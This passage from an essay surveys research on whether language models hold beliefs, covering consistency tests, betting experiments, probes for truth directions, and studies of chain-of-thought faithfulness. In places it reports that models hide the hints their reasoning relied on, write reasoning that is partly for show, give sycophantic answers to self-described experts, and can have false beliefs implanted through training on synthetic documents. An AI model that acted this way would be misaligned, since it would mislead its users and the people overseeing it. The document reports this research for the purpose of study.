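A correct reply to the direct question is weak evidence for any of the candidates, since the model may only be repeating a familiar sentence. The plan for the visit is better evidence, but it can mislead. A parliament can meet outside the capital, as the Dutch parliament does in The Hague, so the chatbot might send people to Canberra because it has the right belief about the parliament and none about the capital. New South Wales also has a parliament in Sydney, so a plan for Sydney might only show that the chatbot misunderstood which parliament the customer meant. We could learn more by having the customer ask for help with a postcard that begins "Greetings from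 Sydney, the capital of Australia", and seeing whether the chatbot corrects it.

Bruce's answers count neither for nor against the assistant's belief, because the customer asked for them. Whether Bruce believes anything is a separate question. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) applies interpretationism to such characters and holds that their mental states arise in the exchange between the user and the model. On that view, Bruce might believe that the capital is Sydney while the assistant playing him believes that it is Canberra. But if Bruce backs down at the first "Are you sure?", as Llama's lightly trained characters usually did, the assistant has not even convincingly portrayed a man who is sure of his answer.

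When the customer insists that the capital is Sydney, the chatbot may reply "You're right, I apologise" and still book the parliamentary visit in Canberra. Politeness has then masked the conversation's belief that the capital is Canberra. If it books Sydney, we should ask what the customer said. A report that the government moved the capital last week would be a reason to change one's mind, but repeating "It's Sydney" three times would not. When repetition alone changes the booking, the conversation didn't have a firm belief to begin with, at least if Schwitzgebel is right that a belief must be fairly stable until new evidence comes in.

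The argument did not change the weights, so a new conversation will probably answer "Canberra" if the company's program has saved nothing. The earlier conversation may have lost the belief while the model kept it. But suppose the program saved a note that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the new conversation relies on it. If we are asking about the weights, the note masks their disposition to produce the right answer, and deleting the note would bring that answer back. If we are asking about the whole system, the note is part of the believer, as a false memory is part of a person, and the system now believes that the capital is Sydney.

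## Experiments on whether a model's answers and choices fit a belief

To find out whether a chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we have to compare its answers with one another and with what it does. Researchers have made such comparisons on a large scale, first by rewording questions and later by asking models to make decisions that depend on how likely something is.

### Rewordings and consequences

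A person who believes something will usually give the same answer however we word the question. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested this on small language models with about 100 million weights. They asked, for example, which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. The models gave matching answers to 69.5 per cent of such pairs in one question set and 25.8 per cent in another.

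They also tested inference. Vertebrates have brains, so anyone who thinks that a viper is a vertebrate should agree that it has a brain. When the models judged the first statement correctly, they got the second right 85.6 per cent of the time. Conversely, a model that denies that a viper has a brain should deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models did this only 16.5 per cent of the time. These results show little sign of belief spreading from a proposition to its consequences, as Price thought it does. A model that had learned the two facts separately would usually get both right, and when it got the second wrong it would still affirm the first.

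Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave a similar test to larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They treated a belief as a consistent pattern of behaviour, and cited Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* to support measuring it with questions and answers. The models reasoned backwards correctly about 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Part of the improvement may come from better questions, because Ward and colleagues removed 593 of the collection's 1,289 examples as flawed. In one of these, the compilers had marked "A flower is a plant" as false.

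These scores are higher than those of 2021, but models have since improved so much that neither set shows how current models would perform. Both studies cover what a model says when asked, and a little of what it infers. Even the good scores for inference are ambiguous, because models in the later study that knew more facts also tended to be more coherent, so much of the coherence could have come from knowing each fact separately.

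Ward and colleagues tested whether new information changed a model's advice. If a user reports a heart attack, a good adviser says to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, the adviser should suggest something else, such as taking an aspirin. GPT-4 changed its advice suitably in 92 per cent of the scenarios about being helpful, while davinci, an older OpenAI model, did so in 3 per cent. The models had to use information that the question did not ask about, but that information was in the user's message, and the models only had to pick from a list of suggestions.

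### One number behind sixteen answers

Chisholm's objection to behavioural definitions of belief also applies to experiments. A model that recommends against testing a patient for kidney disease may think the disease is unlikely, or it may be putting a lot of weight on avoiding a needless test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder deal with this by telling the model what is at stake and asking about the same case in many ways.

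The experiments use 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a short profile of a patient, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and predicts which of two groups will have the higher average result.

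For each case they collected sixteen outputs. Three are statements of likelihood: a probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen are decisions. One simply asks whether to screen the patient, say, or vote the player out. The remaining twelve spell out when acting is worthwhile, in three kinds of wording:

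- an explicit threshold, such as "screen if the probability of disease is at least one third";
- a bet, such as two points gained if the patient has the disease and one point lost if not;
- a comparison of costs, such as a missed case being twice as bad as an unnecessary screening.

These three examples call for the same decision. The bet is worth taking if the probability is above one third, because twice the chance of winning then exceeds the chance of losing. The same reasoning applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes to give four thresholds, from 5 per cent to one third.

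They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, underlies all sixteen outputs for a case and represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. They inferred z from the outputs, much as an examiner infers a candidate's ability from a set of marks. They did not look for it inside the network or equate it with any one answer.

Without further restrictions, we could make z fit almost anything. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to whoever produced it. A system can also be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Like Dennett, he concludes that we need a standard for how a reasonably rational believer would behave. The experiment therefore requires the model to become more likely to act as z rises. It also assumes that once we know z, knowing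 one output doesn't help us predict another, so whatever the sixteen outputs have in common must come from z.

### From belief to action

For decisions with a stated threshold, Smolin and Wilder used this formula when they tested predictions about new wordings and new domains:

> logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Pr(act) is the probability that the model acts, for instance by recommending that a patient be screened. The threshold τ is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, and the odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 0.6 has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Without the logarithms, the formula becomes:

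> odds of acting = e^α × (odds of z ÷ odds of τ)^β

The constant α represents the model's general leaning towards or against acting, which is the same in every case. The constant β measures how strongly the gap between belief and threshold affects whether the model acts. When α is 0 and z equals τ, the model is as likely to act as not.

Suppose, for illustration, that z is 0.6, α is 0 and β is 2. The odds of z are then 1.5. With a threshold τ of one third, the odds of τ are 0.5, and 1.5 ÷ 0.5 is 3. Squaring this gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model acts with a probability of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.75, the odds of τ are 3, and 1.5 ÷ 3 is 0.5. Squaring this gives odds of 0.25, so the probability of acting is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.20. The probability falls because the stakes have changed, while the degree of belief is the same in both cases.

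Other values of β give very different behaviour with the same belief:

| β | Probability of acting when τ = 1/3 | Probability of acting when τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 |

The model's choices hardly depend on its belief when β is 0.2. When β is 10, it nearly always acts if z is above the threshold and nearly always declines if z is below it.

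The formula partly meets Chisholm's objection. The experimenter fixes τ in the instructions, and this takes the place of desire. It works only if the model adopts the stakes it is given, which the experiment can also check. In the main analysis, each kind of decision has its own constants, and Smolin and Wilder inferred from the model's choices the threshold it actually used.

### How well the number predicts

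Smolin and Wilder tested nine models. They fitted the constants on some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three statements of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the statements.

They took pairs of cases in which the model had responded differently and measured how often the predictions put the two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Their responses were only weakly and noisily related to z, though they were more likely to act as it rose, whereas the most capable models almost always acted when z passed a threshold. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve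 the predictions.

The predictions also carried over to new wordings and domains. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, for example using Werewolf and kidney disease to predict decisions about social science. They also changed the wording and domain together. Predictions for the strongest models remained highly accurate, but those for weaker models became much worse.

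Some of the weaker models' apparent contradictions followed a pattern, in which the models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Such a model might give an event a 60 per cent probability but turn down a bet on it at two to one, as if it didn't believe its own figure. But if it is generally reluctant to bet and still accepts bets on likelier events, it may have a degree of belief that it doesn't translate consistently into numbers. The strongest models showed hardly any of this reluctance, and for the best of them a single stated probability did over 90 per cent as well as all the other outputs together.

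This is the best evidence so far that some models' statements and choices fit together as a believer's would. But success in any one domain would prove little. A simple calculator that estimated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would fit the formula almost perfectly, yet few people would say it believed anything about the patient. A capable language model differs from the calculator because it can do the same in other domains, including werewolves and survey results.

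The experiment also leaves out much of what Price and Ryle associated with belief. Every prompt mentions the matter in question and tells the model to reason before answering, so we don't learn whether the model would raise the possibility of kidney disease if a user asked only for help with a diet. We also don't learn whether it would correct someone who denied that possibility, or stick to its view under pressure. The decisions are choices from a list and don't affect a real patient.

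### Opinions that form during reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may reach different conclusions about the same patient when asked more than once. To see how much the reasoning matters, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain and had each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times. They then asked the model for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

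Answers about the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in answers within a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. A second experiment tested how well a model's statements of likelihood predicted its decisions, and the other way round. The predictions were better when the statement and the decision followed the same reasoning, though statements made after different reasoning were still of some use.

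These results fit the earlier suggestion that the weights and a single conversation can have different beliefs. If the same profile leads a model to 20 per cent after one line of thought and 50 per cent after another, we shouldn't say that it believed either figure before it began. It had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe, and the reasoning it happened to produce helped determine the figure. A person who has just met a difficult case might be in a similar position. The experiment tests how an opinion forms and how far it guides the next few choices, but not whether it lasts beyond them, for instance after a change of subject.

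### Information that a stated probability leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses to decide. Suppose a model says "30 per cent" for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses heart disease in only twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to have the disease more often than the other eighty, the model's diagnoses reflect information about the patients that its stated probabilities left out.

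Researchers tested four models on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so neither could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test, but the failure was small for GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting. Adding its decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 per cent on average. The reduction was about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

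The other main test was whether higher stated probabilities went with choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. Six were inconclusive, and in one, Llama on fever in children, the relationship reversed at some point.

Yamin and colleagues proved that a model passes both tests exactly when a more or less rational agent who believes the stated figures could behave as the model does in the task. The agent can have any preferences that depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, which makes the tests a useful answer to Chisholm's objection. If preferences could also depend on the patient's description, any set of choices would pass, because the agent might just prefer diagnosing 70-year-olds.

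Passing the tests would still not prove that a model believes its figures, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too. The tests examine only the link between what a model says and what it chooses in a single task. They do not examine reactions such as surprise, or whether the model uses the same opinion elsewhere.

Yamin and colleagues also tested a kind of inference, using the arithmetic applied earlier to Price's cat. They asked a model for the probability that a patient was ill, the probability of illness given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. Weighting the second set of answers by the third and adding them up should give the first answer. The models' errors were usually larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the data, and models that did well at matching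 choices to probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test. People often get such sums wrong too, so the errors are stronger evidence that a model's beliefs are not perfectly consistent than that it has no beliefs.

### Betting against one's own estimate

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between what models say and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations.

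In one experiment, researchers asked models how likely a future event was, then offered them a bet at the current price on a prediction market, where people trade on such events. A model that puts the chance at 70 per cent should bet on the event if the market price implies 50 per cent, and against it if the price implies 85 per cent. The models bet on the side favoured by their own estimates at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. They did understand the task, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when the bet was on a fair coin.

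Deference to the market can't explain why the models bet against their own estimates. The market price is evidence, and a sensible person may revise his estimate when he learns that many traders disagree with him. But if he moves only part of the way towards the market price, he should make a smaller bet on the same side, and if he accepts the price completely, he has no reason to bet at all.

In the second situation, a model answered general-knowledge questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592, and could use a reliable search tool if it was unsure. Models tended to search more when they had expressed less confidence, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the third situation, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to stick to answers they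 were confident of, though they sometimes abandoned those and defended answers they had doubted.

These experiments test much of what a believer does: relying on an opinion when something is at stake, looking things up when in doubt, and keeping an answer when challenged. They don't test whether the model draws further conclusions from its answer, and the bets, like Smolin and Wilder's, are imaginary. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. Their measures of confidence may have missed what the models were relying on, or the models may have had no settled degree of confidence to rely on. They think both explanations are probably partly right.

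Pal and colleagues' results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. All seven models Pal and colleagues tested are now old, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in weaker models, particularly with bets. The methods also differed. Pal and colleagues treated a model's stated figure as its belief when they worked out how it should bet, while Smolin and Wilder estimated its belief from many outputs and allowed for a general reluctance to bet. A model that chooses consistently but is bad at putting numbers on its opinions would do badly on Pal's test and reasonably well on Smolin and Wilder's. Pal's data show signs of such consistency, since a model that bet one way under one set of instructions nearly always bet the same way under another.

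The effect of reasoning suggests that the mismatch may also arise because Pal and colleagues asked for the estimate in one conversation and observed the action in another, and the model formed different opinions in the two. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) avoids this by comparing a model's stated belief with its move at the same point in a chess game with hidden information. The two still did not always agree. The paper also warns against confusing such a mismatch with a false belief. A player who is sure that the king is on the left and attacks there is acting on his belief, even if the king is on the right.

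Several experiments give a model the option of not answering. If a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, anyone who wants a good score should answer only when fairly sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they mostly kept answering even as higher penalties raised τ in the formula. The models would have done much better by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence.

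Models also differ greatly in how readily they answer questions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a set of factual questions and were later given the option to decline them. GPT-4o declined 85 per cent of the questions it had got wrong, but also 65 per cent of those it had got right. For Qwen 3 235B, the figures were 13 and 7 per cent respectively. A refusal from GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer, and an answer from Qwen is poor evidence that it is confident. These figures compare the models' decisions with the correct answers, so they can't show that a model ignored its own opinion.

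*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In one part of the study, the researchers told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated level, and varied that level. This is easier than working out from a penalty how confident one needs to be. A model might therefore be able to act on its confidence when told how, but fail to do so when it has to infer from the stakes that it should be cautious. In Ryle's terms, such a model would have the capacity to act on its confidence but not the tendency. These experiments test only whether a model answers or declines, and its other dispositions might fit a belief better.

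### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. Hacker's sentence about Stalin is of the same kind. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents himself as believing it is raining when he asserts the first half, then denies that belief in the second. There is no such problem if he is only reading the words aloud.

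Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve models recognise that it is odd to assert something while denying that you believe it. They wrote 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models judged that such sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not generally make the models more willing to accept them.

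The models' answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence. In one version, a teacher asks each pupil to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." The models that reasoned before answering accepted this 53 percentage points more often than when Robin asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, the same change of setting raised acceptance by only 6 points.

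The models may not have worked this out by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations and asked what Robin would be likely to say in each. In one, she has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when the researchers told them that Robin had said that sentence and asked what situation she might be in, they treated the walkway as a likely explanation. These mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a rule they remembered.

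The mentions of Moore are good evidence that the models' training data included discussions of the paradox, though people who have studied philosophy would mention him too. The mismatches are harder to interpret, because someone who has heard an odd remark has to explain it somehow, and may settle on a situation in which they wouldn't have predicted the remark.

The experiment tests whether models understand what other people commit themselves to by asserting something. A model could answer every question about Robin correctly and still make assertions of its own that it never relied on, so to test its beliefs we would have to look at its own assertions. A chatbot that says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and then adds that as an AI it has no beliefs, comes close to producing Moore's sentence itself. If it goes on to plan a visit to the Australian parliament in Canberra, its conduct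 fits its assertion about Canberra better than its denial that it has beliefs.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see which of its other answers change. In 2021, Hase and colleagues adjusted a model's weights until it changed its answer to a single question. When they corrected its answer to a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", its accuracy on the consequences of such statements rose from 58 to about 75 per cent. Its answers to reworded questions also became much more consistent. But the weight changes also altered unrelated answers. In a set of 10,444 statements, the most disruptive 5 per cent of these changes each made at least 211 correct answers wrong. Hase and colleagues found no reason why one answer affected another. When a person learns that vipers are vertebrates, we expect some of their other opinions to change, but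 only related ones.

A newer method is to train a model on many documents, written by another model, that treat a false statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this training changed a Llama model's beliefs even though the model recognised most of the documents as artificial. It often rated them nearly as artificial as documents that carried an explicit warning. A person who knows that a pamphlet is a forgery doesn't usually come to believe it by rereading it, although repetition can have some effect on people too.

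On a dispositional account, an opinion implanted by training can still be a belief. The new opinion also seemed to affect the models' other judgments. After training, they rated artificial documents on the subject as more realistic than the original model had, as we would expect of someone who now agreed with the documents. But these ratings are still answers, so they don't show that the model will act on the implanted fact.

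Safety researchers have a practical reason to care about the difference. If they could convince a model that it had an opportunity to do harm, they could watch what it did without putting anyone in danger. But they would learn little if the model were only playing along. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using false beliefs that the model would consider harmful, since it might refuse to play along with those. The post calls this a slight improvement. However, a model that refuses to state a harmful belief might still hold it, just as the shop's chatbot could know the release date it kept secret.

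A more thorough test could combine this kind of training with Smolin and Wilder's method. Researchers could train a model on documents claiming that a common, harmless medicine causes kidney disease, then show it profiles of patients, some of whom took the medicine, without mentioning the claim in any prompt. If the model had come to believe the claim, z should rise for the patients who took the medicine and not for the others, and the change should appear in its bets and screening decisions as well as its stated probabilities. If the model repeated the claim only when asked about the medicine, the training would have taught it little more than how to answer that question.

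## Inner processes of language models as evidence of belief

Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimated a model's degree of belief from what it said and chose, without looking inside it. A lack of inner states or episodes to inspect could be a reason to apply a dispositional account to language models, but whether they lack them depends on what "inner episode" means. If it means numerical activity in the network, researchers with access can read every number. If it means the reasoning a model writes before it answers, anyone who has the text can read it. If it means conscious thought, nobody has settled whether models have any, and none of the methods described below would detect it.

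### Reading the activity

A network processes a sentence in a series of stages called layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, known as activations, and revises the list at each layer using information from the lists of earlier tokens. It predicts the next token from the last token's list in the final layer. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one sentence to the next and occur at a particular time.

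A probe is a small separate program that tries to work out something about a sentence, such as whether it is true, from the activations alone. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. They gave it 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For each layer, a probe then calculates:

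> probability that the sentence is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Each h is an activation minus its average over the training sentences. Each w is a weight that the probe learns from sentences the researchers have labeled true or false. With only two values of h, 2 and −1, and weights of 1 and 0.5, s would be 1.5 and the probability would be 0.82. Researchers call the full set of weights a truth direction.

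Poulis and colleagues trained the probe on 1,116 of the sentences and tested it on the other 478. Its score was roughly how often it gave a true sentence a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From the fourth layer onwards, the score was almost perfect. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero, which means they almost always gave false sentences higher probabilities than true ones. We would expect this if the activations in those layers registered only whether the city and the country go together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

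Even a probe that makes no mistakes may detect something that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from it. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations that seemed to represent a square. The model's predicted moves changed as they would if it used those activations to keep track of the board.

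### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that what we read from the activations is mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise, beliefs couldn't help to explain why the model does so well. Poulis and colleagues' results for sums such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 fall short, since even a probe trained on sums of this length scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. But the researchers did not check the model's own answers, and a small model may not know whether such a sum is right, in which case there was no true belief for the probe to find.

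A representation is coherent if a high reading for a statement goes with a low reading for its negation, and if rewording the statement doesn't change the reading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe, and Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that they also depend on the layer. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so requiring perfect coherence would be too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' representations and recommends measuring how close they come to it.

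Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. The probe might instead detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence, which on a list of well-known facts would almost always match whether the sentence is true.

Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the activations work for different subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on what they call sycophantic lying. To test for this, they asked the model a question in science or mathematics, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when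 the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

But a mathematician's opinion is evidence, so the model's belief may have changed. If it had, the probes would have been correct not to classify the new answer as a lie. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a lie detector for models needs examples that are definitely lies, and so must already know what the model believes.

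Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the subjects together, and it did well on all of them, so some direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones quite generally. Use, the last of the four conditions, concerns whether the model relies on that direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, the model was using that representation as a belief.

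Ying and colleagues made a similar change in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one subject raised the probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by about 5 per cent on average, while pushing them along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. So the general direction, which had the most uniformity, failed the test of use. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a blend of the specific directions, and that those are what influence the model's output. The effects were small and changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

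This failure matters less for belief than it may seem. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier to find. If a model represented truths about cities differently from truths about sums, we would need two probes to find them, but the model could use both just as well.

### Whether the activations represent anything

Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

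| Condition | Evidence that models meet it |
|---|---|
| The state carries information about the world | Probes recover the Othello board from the activations |
| It affects what the system does | Changing those activations changes the predicted moves |
| It takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind | A model trained to do a form of addition first memorised examples, then developed a general method |
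| Its structure matches the structure of what it represents | GPT-3 saw examples of north and east on a grid of numbers, and could then identify south and west |
| It arose through selection | Training keeps the changes to the weights that improve the model's predictions |

The evidence for the first two conditions is strong, at least for Othello, but the third is more doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", and a study that traced part of Othello-GPT's skill to a collection of rules of thumb.

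The condition about selection comes from theories on which a state's function determines what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, which evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things because these states helped them catch flies. In a language model, they argue, training plays the role of natural selection. But the first phase of training rewards a model for predicting what people write, which is sometimes false. It might therefore produce states that represent what people say rather than what is true. In reply to a similar worry, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that natural selection rewards leaving descendants, yet it produced creatures that track the truth, because doing so is useful. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. To find out which a state represents, we would need to test it on matters where common opinion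 is wrong, such as the capital of Australia.

### Reasoning on the page

A model may not reach its answer in the way its written reasoning describes, even though that reasoning seems much easier to interpret than the model's activations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through that reasoning. If the prompt influences the answer directly, the reasoning may be sensible and still play no part in producing the answer.

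One test is to add a hint about the answer to the prompt. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. Similarly, in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

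In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model arrives at its answer. They gave two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an easier set of multiple-choice questions that mostly tested recall and a harder set in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe on the activations up to that point. Second, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Third, they gave another model the text so far and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer and, if so, which one.

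On the easier questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader of the text became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference of zero would mean that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning may have been for show even when the questions were hard.

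The probe could conceivably have picked up information that the model could not yet use. But on the easier questions, models that had to answer at once also tended to give their eventual answer early. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high, they saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

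Some of the apparent hesitation was genuine. Models changed course or expressed sudden realisations almost exclusively in answers where the probe's reading also shifted substantially. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether these changes in the text happened at the same moment as the shifts in the probe's reading.

### Entertaining a proposition

If a model sometimes works out its answer in its written reasoning, that reasoning might be the nearest thing it has to an occurrent thought. Price held that to believe a proposition, a person must have entertained it, meaning had it in mind and understood it. Models often write down a proposition and then reject it. When asked Schwitzgebel's question about which element is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table, a model may write iron and then correct it to cobalt. This looks like entertaining one proposition and then assenting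 to another.

Writing a sentence down is not enough to entertain it, since a clerk can copy out a sentence in a language he doesn't know. But the model that suggests iron goes on to check the suggestion and draw a conclusion from the result, which the clerk can't do. The network's processing of the words might count as entertaining the suggestion. The words themselves don't entertain anything, just as the figures in a page of long multiplication don't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a proposal to regard written reasoning in a similar way, as an "externalized computational state".

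A model may entertain the propositions in its written reasoning even if that reasoning is unfaithful. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer at the back of the book may still write out the working and understand every line. The student has those propositions in mind, although they aren't how he got the answer. Boppana and colleagues' results therefore bear on whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, but they don't settle whether the model entertained what it wrote.

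Price was writing about people, who are usually aware of what they are considering. If entertaining a proposition requires this awareness, a model's written reasoning can count as entertaining one only if the model is conscious. If it requires only that the proposition be available to examine, use or reject, some written reasoning already counts.

A model may also represent a concept without writing about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations then resembled the pattern for aquariums, and more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But "aquariums" isn't true or false, so this is evidence that the models represented something like an idea, not a proposition.

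The same difficulty affects a more ambitious experiment. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", then asked what the capital is. To see which city dominated a model's activity while it reasoned, they replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x" with the model's activations and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. They did this at every layer and step, and treated the results as the strengths of two competing beliefs.

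Hume would have objected that having an idea in mind is different from believing it. His two readers of the same book have the same ideas in mind but different beliefs, and a model might likewise have New York in mind because it is rejecting the claim. A control condition partly answers this objection. When Gemma 3 27B was given only the question, the right answer led by 0.45, on a scale where 1 would mean that it appeared at every layer and step and the wrong answer never did. The right answer still led by 0.34 when the prompt merely mentioned the wrong one, as in "New York is a city", but the wrong answer led by 0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Strengthening the activity for one of the answers also made models choose it in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, so the activity influences what they say. But the wrong answer's lead was largest, at 0.49, when the prompt ordered the model to treat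 the user as authoritative, and a model can follow such an order without believing what it then says.

### Models' reports about themselves

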